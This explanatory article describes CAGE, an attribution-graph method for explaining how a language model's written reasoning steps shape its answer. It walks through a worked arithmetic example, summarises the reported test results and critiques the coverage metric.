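Attributions can also miss what mattered when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as many do. Suppose the prompt is "Ana has three bags. Each bag holds four apples. She eats two. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". To explain the last line, many methods keep the earlier line in place and remove parts of the prompt. Removing "Ana has three bags" then changes little, because the earlier line still contains "12". That sentence therefore gets a score near zero, although the model would probably have given a different answer if the sentence had been missing from the start.

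Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a remedy called CAGE:

1. For every generated sentence, score all the earlier sentences, both those in the prompt and those the model wrote.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Follow every path from the prompt to the answer, multiply the scores along it, and add up the results for each prompt sentence.

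Suppose the last line of the example gets 60% of its influence from "3 × 4 = 12" and 40% from the sentence about eating two apples. The line "3 × 4 = 12" depends equally on the sentence about the bags and the sentence about their contents.

| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on the last line | Influence through "3 × 4 = 12" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has three bags | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
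| Each bag holds four apples | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| She eats two | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A method that counts only direct influence would give all the credit to "She eats two".

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE in December 2025 with five ways of calculating the scores in the first step, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results come from deletion tests on maths problems, long questions and lists of facts. Adding the paths improved the explanation in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 16% for the maths problems and 11% for the other two tasks. Each comparison used the same first-step scores with and without the paths, so this is good evidence that indirect influence matters.

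The test with a known answer is less convincing. The researchers inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and measured coverage, the share of original sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. For one method on a Qwen model, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. But in the paper's illustrated example, distractors alternate with original sentences. If a prompt has four of each, a method that gives all eight sentences the same score gets a perfect coverage of 1, even though its scores don't distinguish the distractors from the problem. CAGE tends to spread the score over more sentences, and its coverage may be higher for that reason alone.

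CAGE also needs more access than a typical chatbot offers. Two of its five versions use the model's internals (gradients or attention weights), and the other three need its output probabilities. Even with this access, CAGE doesn't directly observe how the model reasons, and Walker and Ewetz describe its graph as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. The graph is based on the assumption that influence passes from step to step in fixed proportions. It also leaves out negative influence, so it can't show that a sentence made a step less likely.

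A user can test whether the model used a written step if the interface allows edits to a partly written answer. In the example, the user could change "12" to "15" and let the model continue. If it then answers "13", it relied on the number in its own text. If it still answers "10", it probably worked out the result from the prompt again instead of using the written step. Neither result would show how the model does the subtraction internally.
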